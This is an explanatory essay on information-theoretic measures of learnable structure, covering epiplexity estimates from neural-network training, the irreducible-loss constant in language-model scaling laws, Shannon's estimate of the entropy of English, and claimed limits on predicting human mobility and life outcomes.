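Larger amounts of epiplexity are plausible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2026), an independent commentary, gives the example of all theorems that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. A short program can find them by trying every string of symbols, so an observer with unlimited time needs little structure. An observer with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that contains the most reusable parts of mathematics. But nobody has proved this intuition about the best program.

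### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. They measure the structure a network has learned by estimating how many bits it takes to describe the training that produced its weights. Counting the bits in the weights themselves would greatly overestimate that structure, because 160 million weights at 16 bits each take 2.56 billion bits even before training.

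Their simpler method uses the training-loss curve. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using the network's current probabilities, and both train their networks on that example before going on to the next. The receiver ends up with all the examples and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the trained network would need to encode the same examples leaves an estimate for the network alone:

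|P| ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(z_i) − log 1/P_M(z_i)]

where P_i is the network just before it trains on example z_i, and P_M is the final network. This is the area under the loss curve above its final value.

The ten-coin problem shows why this area can measure structure. An ideal Bayesian learner's total excess loss approaches 10 bits, the number needed to identify one of 1,024 subsets. But a slow learner that predicted 50 per cent for 10,000 labels before finding the subset would have an area of at least 5,310 bits, and one that never found it would have an area of zero.

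Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss-curve method isn't rigorous, for two reasons. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper limit on the shortest possible one, so the difference could be too high or too low. The subtraction also relies on a theorem about programs with unlimited running time, so at best it shows that a program of about the estimated length exists, not that it would run within the time limit.

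The more rigorous method uses a teacher and a student. The teacher network trains on real data, and the student trains on examples that the teacher generates. To rebuild the student, a receiver needs those generated examples, but any typical ones will do. The sender therefore doesn't have to pay for all their random details. Each one costs about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which is small when the two networks nearly agree. The estimate is the sum over all training steps:

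|P| ≈ Σ D(teacher_i‖student_i)

A program that trains a network and then encodes data with it has a known running time. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens (such as characters or pixels) takes about 6ND operations, and encoding another D tokens takes about 2ND. For N = 160 million and D = 5 billion, the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

With either method, the researchers try many network sizes and training lengths and keep the shortest total description. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the teacher–student one, but the two estimates give similar rankings of datasets. The teacher–student method takes 2 to 10 times as long.

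Finzi and colleagues say their time limit covers both training and using a model. This is true of their estimates, because the program they measure includes its own training, but the formal definition limits only how long a program runs, not how long it takes to find. In the 100-coin problem, a program can store the right subset in 100 bits and run very fast, so with enough labels the formal epiplexity includes those 100 bits. The epiplexity estimated from a network that failed to learn the subset would be near zero. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning is carried out.

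### Simple rules that look random

Finzi and colleagues tested the measures on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A single rule, one of 256 possible, determines every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of one rule, given the starting row. They measured the information in 100 million cells of final rows.

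| Rule | What it does | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats in a simple cycle | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks chaotic | Nearly the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Produces moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. For rule 30 the loss never improved, and for rule 54 it kept falling slowly with more computing power.

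These results don't follow from the formal definition. A short program can apply any of the three rules 48 times, which takes 3,072 cell updates for each row and about 5 billion for the whole dataset, far less work than training the networks. With the starting rows given, all three datasets should therefore have no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues say that using a single type of network probably adds only minor errors to their estimates, but here it determines the result. The experiment measures what a transformer can learn when it must predict the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues also allow a version of epiplexity restricted to one type of network, but it depends on a choice of predictors, much as V-information does.

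Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much this choice matters. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 rows, one every four steps. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity rose with computing power. Beyond a certain point, writing out the steps gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. The networks had probably learned the short rule and no longer needed many facts about moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare for natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

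### The order of the data

The total Shannon entropy of two variables is the same whichever one is predicted first. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order can change the total for time-bounded entropy. Let X be n random bits and let Y be f(X), where f is a one-way function that gives each input a different n-bit output. Predicting X first takes about n bits, and predicting Y from X then takes almost none. Predicting Y first also takes about n bits, but X is then hard to compute from Y, so the total is larger. As n grows, the gap between the two totals eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

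To see why, suppose a fast model guesses X from Y by sampling from its predicted distribution. Its chance of guessing right is the average probability it gives to the true X. If f is one-way, this chance must be extremely small, so the average log loss must be large. For example, a one-in-a-million chance means an average loss of at least about 20 bits.

The researchers trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which they say is believed to be one-way. The networks reached the Shannon limit when predicting forwards, but not when predicting backwards. However, rule 30 is easy to reverse if the whole later row is visible. A cell's new value is the exclusive-or of its left neighbour with a bit that is 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is 1. Someone who guesses two adjacent cells in the earlier row can therefore work out the next cell to the left, and so on around the ring. Each step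 has only four possible guesses, so there are at most 65,536 combinations for all eight. A fast method therefore exists, and the networks' shortfall when predicting backwards shows only that they failed to learn it.

In a more natural test, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess, written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, which follows directly from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to predict moves that could have led to it. The position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. With little computing power there was no gap, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

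The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks of both kinds on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. The first task was to find the best moves in difficult puzzles, and the two kinds did about equally well. The second was to sort positions into nine bands based on a chess program's evaluation of which side was ahead and by how much, and the position-first network was significantly more accurate.

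Finzi and colleagues conclude that inferring the moves had given the position-first network a richer understanding of the board. Familiarity with the format could also explain the result. In the evaluation task, the network is given a position and must predict something that comes after it, as in the position-first training. The other network had seen positions only at the end of its training texts, so it had never had to predict anything from one. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which start with a sequence of moves. The experiment compared only two versions of one dataset, so it can't separate the effect of epiplexity from that of format.

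### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also used the teacher–student method to compare web text, chess games and small images, with 5 billion tokens of each and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A token was one character of text or chess notation, or the brightness of one pixel on a scale of 256 levels. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Images had the most information in total, but more than 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. In all three datasets, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

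They suggest this helps explain why training on text gives models abilities that carry over to many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't. The ranking fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three datasets, which also differ in many other ways. The estimates also depend on how the data are divided into tokens. In a rougher calculation from published scaling laws, replacing pixels with codes for larger visual patterns raised the epiplexity of images considerably, though text still had the most.

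Finzi and colleagues also re-examined an existing method for selecting a language model's training text during training. It favours the parts of a collection on which the loss is falling fastest. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 125 billion tokens, the method produced better results on later tasks and higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, because favouring text with fast-falling loss tends to increase the area under the loss curve. The better task results are more informative, but they don't show that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

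### Structure that does not help

Finzi and colleagues emphasize that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on a given task. Their definition counts all the structure in the best program, whether or not it is relevant to that task. A network could learn a great deal from chess games without getting any better at predicting the weather.

Follow-up work found the same problem in networks trained to maximize an approximation to epiplexity. Estimating epiplexity in full requires whole training runs, so Zhang and Levin devised a quick approximate score for a network's representations, the lists of numbers that it produces for its inputs. The score is based on a linear map fitted to predict the representations from a fixed observer's random features, and it is high if the map is strong in many independent directions. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional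 Objectives*, prove that two representations can have the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. Suppose images vary independently in shape and colour. A representation that records only shape can score as highly as one that records only colour, but it is useless for naming the colour.

Vivekananda and colleagues also trained networks on 1.28 million unlabelled photographs, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting representations to name what was in a picture. Training with the quick score gave an accuracy of 3.2 per cent when the observer was given whole images and 7.0 per cent when it was given only parts of them. A different score, which rewarded representations that the observer could predict, gave 3.3 per cent. The observer predicted these representations much better, removing 84 per cent of the prediction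 error, compared with 19 per cent for the most accurate version. The most predictable representation was clearly not the most useful one, although the training was short, each version was run only twice, and all the accuracies were low.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring how much epiplexity a system gains per joule it uses. It redefines epiplexity as the mutual information between the system's internal state and the hidden facts about its environment, and keeps the two-part description as a practical substitute when those facts are unknown. The new definition measures what a particular system has acquired, but it again assumes an observer with unlimited computing time. In the 100-coin problem, a system that merely stored 332 labelled examples would have nearly 100 bits of mutual information with the subset, even if it could never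 work out which coins mattered.

To measure structure that is useful to an investor, Noguer i Alonso counts only the structure that lets a new model predict a chosen target, such as next month's returns, better than a benchmark model does. The paper then subtracts the bits needed to describe the new model. This excludes patterns that are real but useless for the investor's purpose. The result applies only to the chosen target, whereas Finzi and colleagues wanted to compare datasets without choosing a task in advance.

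## The floor under a language model's loss

Data that look random to a learner with limited computing power may contain structure that a stronger learner could find. Language model researchers usually assume that there is a limit to how much more structure stronger learners can find. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its average log loss falls as developers add parameters and training data. The formulas that researchers fit to this decline include a constant called the irreducible loss. Many papers treat this constant as the entropy of natural text, below which no model's average loss could fall.

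### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon estimated the entropy of English long before anyone had a good statistical model of it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he showed people the beginning of a passage and had them guess the next letter or space until they got it right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times.

The number of guesses people need for each letter gives an upper and a lower limit on the entropy of the text. Someone who would make the same guesses could recover the passage from these numbers alone, so the passage has no more entropy than the numbers do. The lower limit assumes that people guess letters in order of their true probability. It is the average entropy in a mixture of flat distributions, each with some number of equally likely letters, that would produce the same numbers of guesses. If people find 80 per cent of letters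 on the first guess, 10 per cent on the second and 10 per cent on the third, the entropy is between 0.475 and 0.922 bits per letter.

Shannon's range for 100 letters of context was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives about 1.3 bits per character as the established figure for contexts of that length. People don't guess in the ideal order, which makes both of Shannon's limits too high, so the true figure could be below 0.6.

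### The constant in the scaling law

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their final losses. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. They correspond roughly to the costs of the family and of training in the three-part split of a model's loss. E is what remains when N and D are both infinite, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

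Their published fit, in nats per token, was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats, which is the constant plus 0.08 for the model's limited size and 0.16 for its limited data.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI had already interpreted such constants as estimates of the data's entropy. They fitted constants for several kinds of data, including images and video, and interpreted the rest of the loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. This interpretation depends on what they called "plausible assumptions" about infinite data and computing power. The models must approach the true distribution as they grow. If they approach a less accurate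 distribution, the constant includes a permanent KL divergence as well as the entropy.

The estimate of E has already changed once. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published parameters added a further bias. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would also have required more than 600,000 training runs. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the formula to the same reconstructed data and got an E of 1.82.

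This correction barely changes Chinchilla's predicted loss, which becomes 1.97 nats. But the part that a larger model and more data could remove falls by more than a third, from 0.25 nats to 0.16. The formula can therefore predict a model's loss well even when the distance from that loss to the floor is uncertain.

Developers mainly use the formula to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. E is the same for every division, so the formula can be useful for this purpose even if E isn't the entropy of anything.

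### From nats per token to bits per byte

Models divide text into tokens differently, so a loss per token means little without the average length of a token. To convert nats per token to bits per byte, multiply by 1.443 and divide by the number of bytes per token. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of openly released models, on 92,160 tokens that covered 432,878 bytes. That is 4.70 bytes per token. At this length, an E of 1.82 nats per token is

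1.82 × 1.443 / 4.70 = 0.56 bits per byte

If Chinchilla's tokens averaged 4 bytes, the same E would be 0.66 bits per byte. A byte of plain English text is usually one character, so both figures can be compared with Shannon's range.

Longer tokens raise a model's loss per token even when it predicts the text equally well. Delphi, another model family in the same study, used tokens averaging 4.92 bytes. A loss of 0.6 bits per byte is 1.95 nats per Pythia token and 2.05 nats per Delphi token.

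### Floors close to the best models, and one above them

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed a floor to calculate how much of each model's loss was avoidable. Their estimates of this floor, converted to bits per byte where necessary, are close to the losses of the best models they tested.

| Text and context | Fitted floor | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web text, up to 512 bytes of context | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
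| Web text collected in August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
| C4, web text from 2019, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.630 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |

In the first row, the best model is only 0.044 bits per byte above the floor. But every fitted floor is an extrapolation, and the second row shows how uncertain it can be. The researchers measured models from five families on the same text and assumed that all five families were approaching the same floor, each at its own rate. A floor of 0.458 fitted best, but floors from 0.375 to 0.508 fitted nearly as well. The researchers cut the range off at 0.481 because the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had already reached that loss. That model could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.106 bits per byte above the floor.

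The floor in the third row came from an earlier fit, and two models have since reached a lower loss. The fit may have overestimated the floor. The models may also have seen some of the test passages in training, because C4 is old and widely used, and a model that has memorized a passage can have a loss on it far below the entropy. To reduce this risk, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues collected recent text for their main comparison, although new pages can still quote old ones.

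*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes E as a lower bound "unattainable by any model", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also equates it with the entropy of natural text. The entropy is such a bound, but the C4 result shows that the fitted value of E need not be.

### How the formula affects the floor

Two formulas can fit the same losses well and give different floors. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on computer code. The Chinchilla formula fitted the losses with an average error of 1.03 per cent and gave a floor of 0.219. Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, had an average error of 0.82 per cent and gave a floor of zero.

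Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with a larger computing budget. Their losses were between 0.254 and 0.259. Farseer's predictions were within about 1 per cent of the actual losses, while the Chinchilla formula's were 1.7 to 3.5 per cent too high. About a seventh of these models' remaining loss is avoidable if the Chinchilla formula's floor is right, and all of it is avoidable if Farseer's is right.

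Farseer's floor of zero is implausible, despite its better predictions. With unlimited data, its fitted formula gives a model with a trillion parameters a loss of about 0.01, which means the model typically assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the correct token. Code isn't that predictable, because programmers have too much freedom in choosing names and writing comments. Farseer predicted the loss of slightly larger models well, but that is much easier than finding the limit at infinite size.

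Other papers find the same weakness in the Chinchilla formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fit Hoffmann and colleagues' full set of runs well, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions got worse the further it extrapolated. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula and compares it with Chinchilla's. When both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, their errors at the largest scales were similar, at 2.3 for the new formula and 2.5 for Chinchilla's, but with a sparser set of runs the errors were 1.6 and 9.8.

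A constant can also improve a fit when the true floor is known to be zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress a language model's internal signals and then reconstruct them. A large enough network can reconstruct the signals perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but their formula fitted substantially worse without a constant term. They suspect that some parts of the signals have less structure than others, and that the loss on those parts falls much more slowly as the network grows. On random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real signals. At that rate, making the network ten times larger removes only 9 per cent of the loss. Over the sizes that anyone can test, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a constant.

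Leaving the constant out doesn't work either. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without it. Dropping the constant nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. The losses level off as the models grow, and a power law without a constant must fall towards zero, so it can match this only by falling more slowly from the start. Fitting the losses over the range of the data therefore requires some constant, but that doesn't show that the constant is the entropy.

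### Context length and the choice of models

The entropy of the next token depends on how much earlier text the forecaster sees, and more context can only lower it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly it falls. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. They assumed that

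H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where H_∞ is the limit for unlimited context. Long contexts rarely repeat, so instead of counting them, the researchers trained language models on more and more text and used their losses, which are upper bounds on H_n and settled towards a stable curve when n was small. The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and 0.265 for articles from Wikipedia. Halving the excess over the limit would therefore take about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for the articles.

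This decline may explain part of the scaling law. A model can use a token n places back only if the training data show that it matters. Cagnetta and colleagues found that correlations between tokens weaken roughly as n^(−β), while the random error in measuring them from P training tokens shrinks as 1/√P. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss falls as

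P^(−γ/(2β))

The measured values of β give exponents of 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for the articles, which agreed well with the losses of trained models. On this account, more data mostly helps a model use longer contexts, so a loss that has stopped falling may only reflect the limit on the model's context.

The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted the power law to the losses without subtracting a limiting value. Their exponents therefore don't show whether the entropy of text levels off above zero, or at what value.

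A restricted family of models raises the fitted constant too. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, and fitting the Chinchilla formula gave an E of 2.80 nats per token instead of 1.82. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the text was different. But the networks differed from one another only in width, so 2.80 is at best the limit for very wide two-layer networks that see 100 tokens. Logistic regression on the coins of noisy XOR has a floor above the entropy for the same reason.

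A model's average loss on enough unseen text is a reliable upper bound on the entropy of that kind of text. The fitted constant is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A model's stated uncertainty can't locate the floor either, even if the model is well calibrated, because a model that ignores its input can also be well calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public models, the log loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent, but such a small drop doesn't show that the models were near the floor.

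### Entropy of which text?

Barkeshli and colleagues also argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model that assigns every text a probability. Artificial data doesn't have this problem. For instance, they generated sequences from a table of word-pair probabilities, and that table determines the entropy.

If we defined the distribution as a random draw from a fixed collection, its entropy would be absurdly low. Choosing one of a billion documents takes only about 30 bits, and after a sentence or two, the rest of the document would usually be certain. When people speak of the entropy of text, they mean the entropy over all the texts that could have been written, including those that never were.

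One can still usefully ask how low the average loss of a model trained before August 2026 could go on web pages written later, for a given kind of page and amount of context. The answer would differ between legal contracts, chat messages and poems, so E describes a particular mixture of texts rather than language in general.

### Can scaling pass the floor on a task?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a limit that no amount of scaling can pass. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired output. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

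R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

which is the share of the output's entropy that the prompt removes. The model's internal signals are computed from the prompt, and its answer is computed from those signals. By the data processing inequality, the answer can't have more mutual information with Y than the prompt has, whatever the model's design or size.

This is exact for a fixed distribution and prompt. But "reliability" may not be the right name for R*. In the noisy XOR problem, R* is 0.531, even though the best predictor gives the right label 90 per cent of the time.

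Majumdar proves in a second theorem that the limit also changes with the input. Extra context raises R* by the information it adds about the output, divided by H(Y). In noisy XOR, for example, adding the record of flips raises R* from 0.531 to 1. Search tools, documents and clarifying questions can add context, so a limit for one prompt isn't a limit for a system that can look things up. Majumdar accepts this, and separates gaps that context could close from gaps due to taste, where no fact determines which output is right.

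A harder problem is that Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as context the model never observes, but a model can acquire world knowledge in training and store it in its parameters. In the ten-coin problem, suppose the prompt is the ten coins and the subset that determines the label counts as missing context. Averaged over all 1,024 subsets, the label is a fair coin toss for every prompt except the one where all the coins show 0, so H(Y|X) is almost 1 bit. A model that has learned the subset from training examples has a log loss of 0.469 bits, far below this supposed floor.

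One can avoid this by treating the subset as a fixed fact about the world, so that H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits and the theorem holds. But then the floor no longer includes the model's ignorance of the subset, and more training data can remove that ignorance. The theorem therefore can't show that scaling won't help with questions whose answers are facts missing from the prompt.

The limit on prediction also depends on what counts as a correct output, because many different programs can pass the same tests. If a task has 1,000 equally likely correct programs, the log loss can't be below about 10 bits per program. A model will reproduce a particular reference program only one time in 1,000, but it could still pass the tests every time. Majumdar makes the same distinction and measures the ceiling for code by what the program does.

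Majumdar offers benchmark scores as evidence that ceilings differ between tasks. On most writing benchmarks, the five best models have similar scores that are well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks the scores level off only near 100 per cent. These results fit the theory, but similar scores may also mean that the models share a weakness, or that the graders can't distinguish good writing from better writing.

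### What a small gap can hide

Even if the best models are close to the floor, they may be far from the best possible performance on important tasks. An average over tokens gives every token the same weight, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the result of a difficult calculation. A model that gives the correct result a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits on that token, while a model that can do the calculation has almost no loss. The difference in average loss is only 0.01 bits per token, or about 0.002 bits per byte.

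Kimi-K2-Base's loss is 0.044 bits per byte above the fitted floor. This gap could come from an avoidable loss of 10 bits on one token in 48, or mostly from tiny errors on ordinary words, which would matter much less. The average loss would be the same in either case.

Some evidence suggests that as language models grow, they improve more slowly on hard tokens than on easy ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared copies of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The copies' predictions became more alike as the models grew, but more slowly for tokens that were hard for a separate model to predict. Those tokens therefore accounted for a growing share of the disagreement. Disagreement between copies is only part of the avoidable loss, though, since all the copies can make the same mistake. A token can also be hard to predict because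 it is truly random.

### People and models at next-token prediction

A model can also have lower loss than people without having greater general ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on web text. One experiment measured how often their first choice of next token was right, and the other estimated their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits. People did consistently worse than small models such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, although models at the time were generally considered worse than people at answering questions and writing code.

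The models' lead has probably grown since then. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests on recent text, a model with 1.28 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-Neo-1.3B, had a loss of 0.736 bits per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss was 35 per cent lower, at 0.481.

These results show that human prediction is a poor guide to the entropy of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is also below the bottom of Shannon's range, but the comparison isn't direct, because the model had up to 1,024 tokens of context and Shannon's subjects had only 100 letters.

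## From measured entropy to claims that people and events are unpredictable

Researchers have also used estimates of the entropy of human behaviour to argue that prediction has a limit. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) estimated the entropy of phone users' movements and concluded that nobody could predict a typical user's location more than about 93 per cent of the time. Their university, Northeastern, announced the finding in a press release titled *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The headline is misleading because 93 per cent was an upper limit that no predictor had reached. The figure also applied only to which phone tower a person was near in a given hour.

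### From phone records to 93 per cent

Song and colleagues started with about 10 million anonymous phone customers and selected 50,000 who had used their phones at least once every two hours on average and had visited more than two places. The phone company recorded the nearest tower at each call, and a tower covered about 3 square kilometres. The researchers divided three months of records into hours. A typical user's location was unknown in about 70 per cent of these hours, so they estimated how entropy depended on the share of missing hours and extrapolated to a complete record. They tested this method on 100 users whose location they knew every hour, and it worked well when less than 80 per cent of the hours were missing. They therefore dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps.

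To estimate entropy, they used a compression method that looks for repetition. For each hour, it finds the shortest sequence of places, starting at that hour, that has not occurred earlier in the record. If a record of n hours has sequences of lengths λ₁ to λₙ, the estimate in bits per hour is

S = n·log n / Σ λᵢ

A repetitive record has long sequences and therefore a low estimated entropy. For fair coin tosses, the sequences are about log₂ n tosses long, so the estimate is about 1 bit per toss.

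The most common result was about 0.8 bits per hour. If the number of possible places, N, is 50, Fano's inequality becomes h(e) + 5.61e = 0.8, where 5.61 is log 49. The lowest possible error rate e is then 0.074, so no predictor can be right more than 92.6 per cent of the time. For 64 places the limit is 92.8 per cent. Song and colleagues found that most users' limits were close to 93 per cent, however far they usually travelled, and that none was below 80 per cent.

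Even if the entropy is right, the best possible predictor may fall well short of this ceiling, because the error rate can be as high as half the entropy, which is 40 per cent for an entropy of 0.8 bits. Song and colleagues narrowed the range by guessing that each user would be at the place they visited most at that hour of the week. The guess was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and 90 per cent at night. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same records to choose the places and check the guesses. Each hour of the week occurs about 13 times in three months, and a typical user's location was known for only about four of those times.

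### Short records and changing habits

The ceiling is only as accurate as the entropy estimate. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that compression estimates approach the true entropy very slowly and are usually too high, especially when a record is short or contains many places. An estimate that is too high makes the ceiling too low. If the true entropy were 0.6 bits instead of 0.8, the ceiling for 50 places would be 95 per cent.

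The method also assumes that people's habits stay the same. Someone who spent three months alternating between home and the office would have an entropy near zero and a ceiling near 100 per cent. If they then moved to another city, no predictor could find them from those records. Someone who travelled for three months and then settled down could be much easier to predict than their ceiling allows.

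### Hours, moves and places

Much of the 93 per cent comes from people staying where they are. Suppose a person has a one in ten chance of moving each hour, and each move is equally likely to be to any of 49 other places. The entropy is h(0.1) + 0.1 × log 49, or 1.03 bits per hour, and the ceiling is exactly 90 per cent. A predictor can reach it by always answering "the same place as last hour". If the person is known to be about to move, the best guess of the destination is right only one time in 49.

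Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, calculated a ceiling of about 71 per cent on the accuracy of predicting the next place a person visits, rather than their location in the next time interval. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* measured entropy per move and found about 5 bits, compared with Song and colleagues' 0.8 bits per hour.

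The ceiling also depends on N, the number of places a person has visited. Fano's inequality allows for errors spread over all N places, but a person can't reach all of them in one step. *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) replaces N with the largest number of different places that each person went to next from any one location in their record. At an entropy of 0.8 bits, reducing N from 50 to 10 would lower the ceiling from 93 to 90 per cent. The effect is larger when the entropy is higher.

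They applied both formulas to satellite-positioning records of up to 42 people. They included only journeys, which removed much of the time people spent sitting still.

| Size of a place | 5-minute steps, old ceiling | 5-minute steps, refined | Hourly steps, old ceiling | Hourly steps, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 m across | 86% | 75% | 68% | 45% |
| About 400 m across | 93% | 89% | 74% | 59% |
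| About 1.6 km across | 96% | 94% | 81% | 74% |

The refined ceiling ranges from 45 to 94 per cent in this table, so a figure for "the predictability of human movement" means little without the time step and the size of a place. The refined figures could also be too low, because a person's record doesn't show every place they might go next.

Smith and colleagues note that a high ceiling means only that good prediction isn't ruled out, while a low one suggests that location records alone won't be enough. A predictor that also uses someone's calendar could exceed either ceiling, because both apply only to predictions made from past locations alone.

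### Models that beat the ceiling

A model can exceed a true ceiling on predictability only by luck. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) calculated ceilings for three sets of location records and trained seven kinds of model to predict the next place. The best were neural networks designed to remember earlier parts of a sequence.

| Records | Supposed ceiling | Model using the last two places | Best model |
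|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| NMDC (Lake Geneva region) | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Kulkarni and colleagues report that in an earlier study of 500,000 phone users, published in 2013, Lu and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 88 per cent but reached an accuracy of 91 per cent with a model that used only the current place.

Kulkarni and colleagues mainly blame the compression method, which misses connections between distant parts of a record and so overestimates the entropy. A different compression method gave lower entropies for the same records. They also argue that the ceiling depends on the false assumption that people's movements have no long memory. But Fano's inequality doesn't require that assumption, so long memory matters only because it makes the entropy harder to estimate.

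Pooling may be another cause, because the researchers calculated one ceiling for each whole dataset but averaged the models' accuracy over individuals. PrivaMov's 100 users had 2,651 places between them, and the pooled entropy was 6.63 bits. One person's movements among their own usual places could have a much lower entropy. Whatever the cause, the ceilings did not apply to the models' predictions.

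### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers studying people's lives often infer a limit on prediction from failed predictions instead of from an entropy estimate. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organized and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study had collected data on the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had just collected data at age 15 that outside researchers hadn't yet seen.

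Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or experienced material hardship, whether a parent or carer had been laid off, and whether a carer had taken part in job training. The organizers released these outcomes for half the families and withheld the rest. They scored predictions of the withheld outcomes by R², the share of an outcome's variance that a model accounts for.

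160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by only about 11 per cent. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

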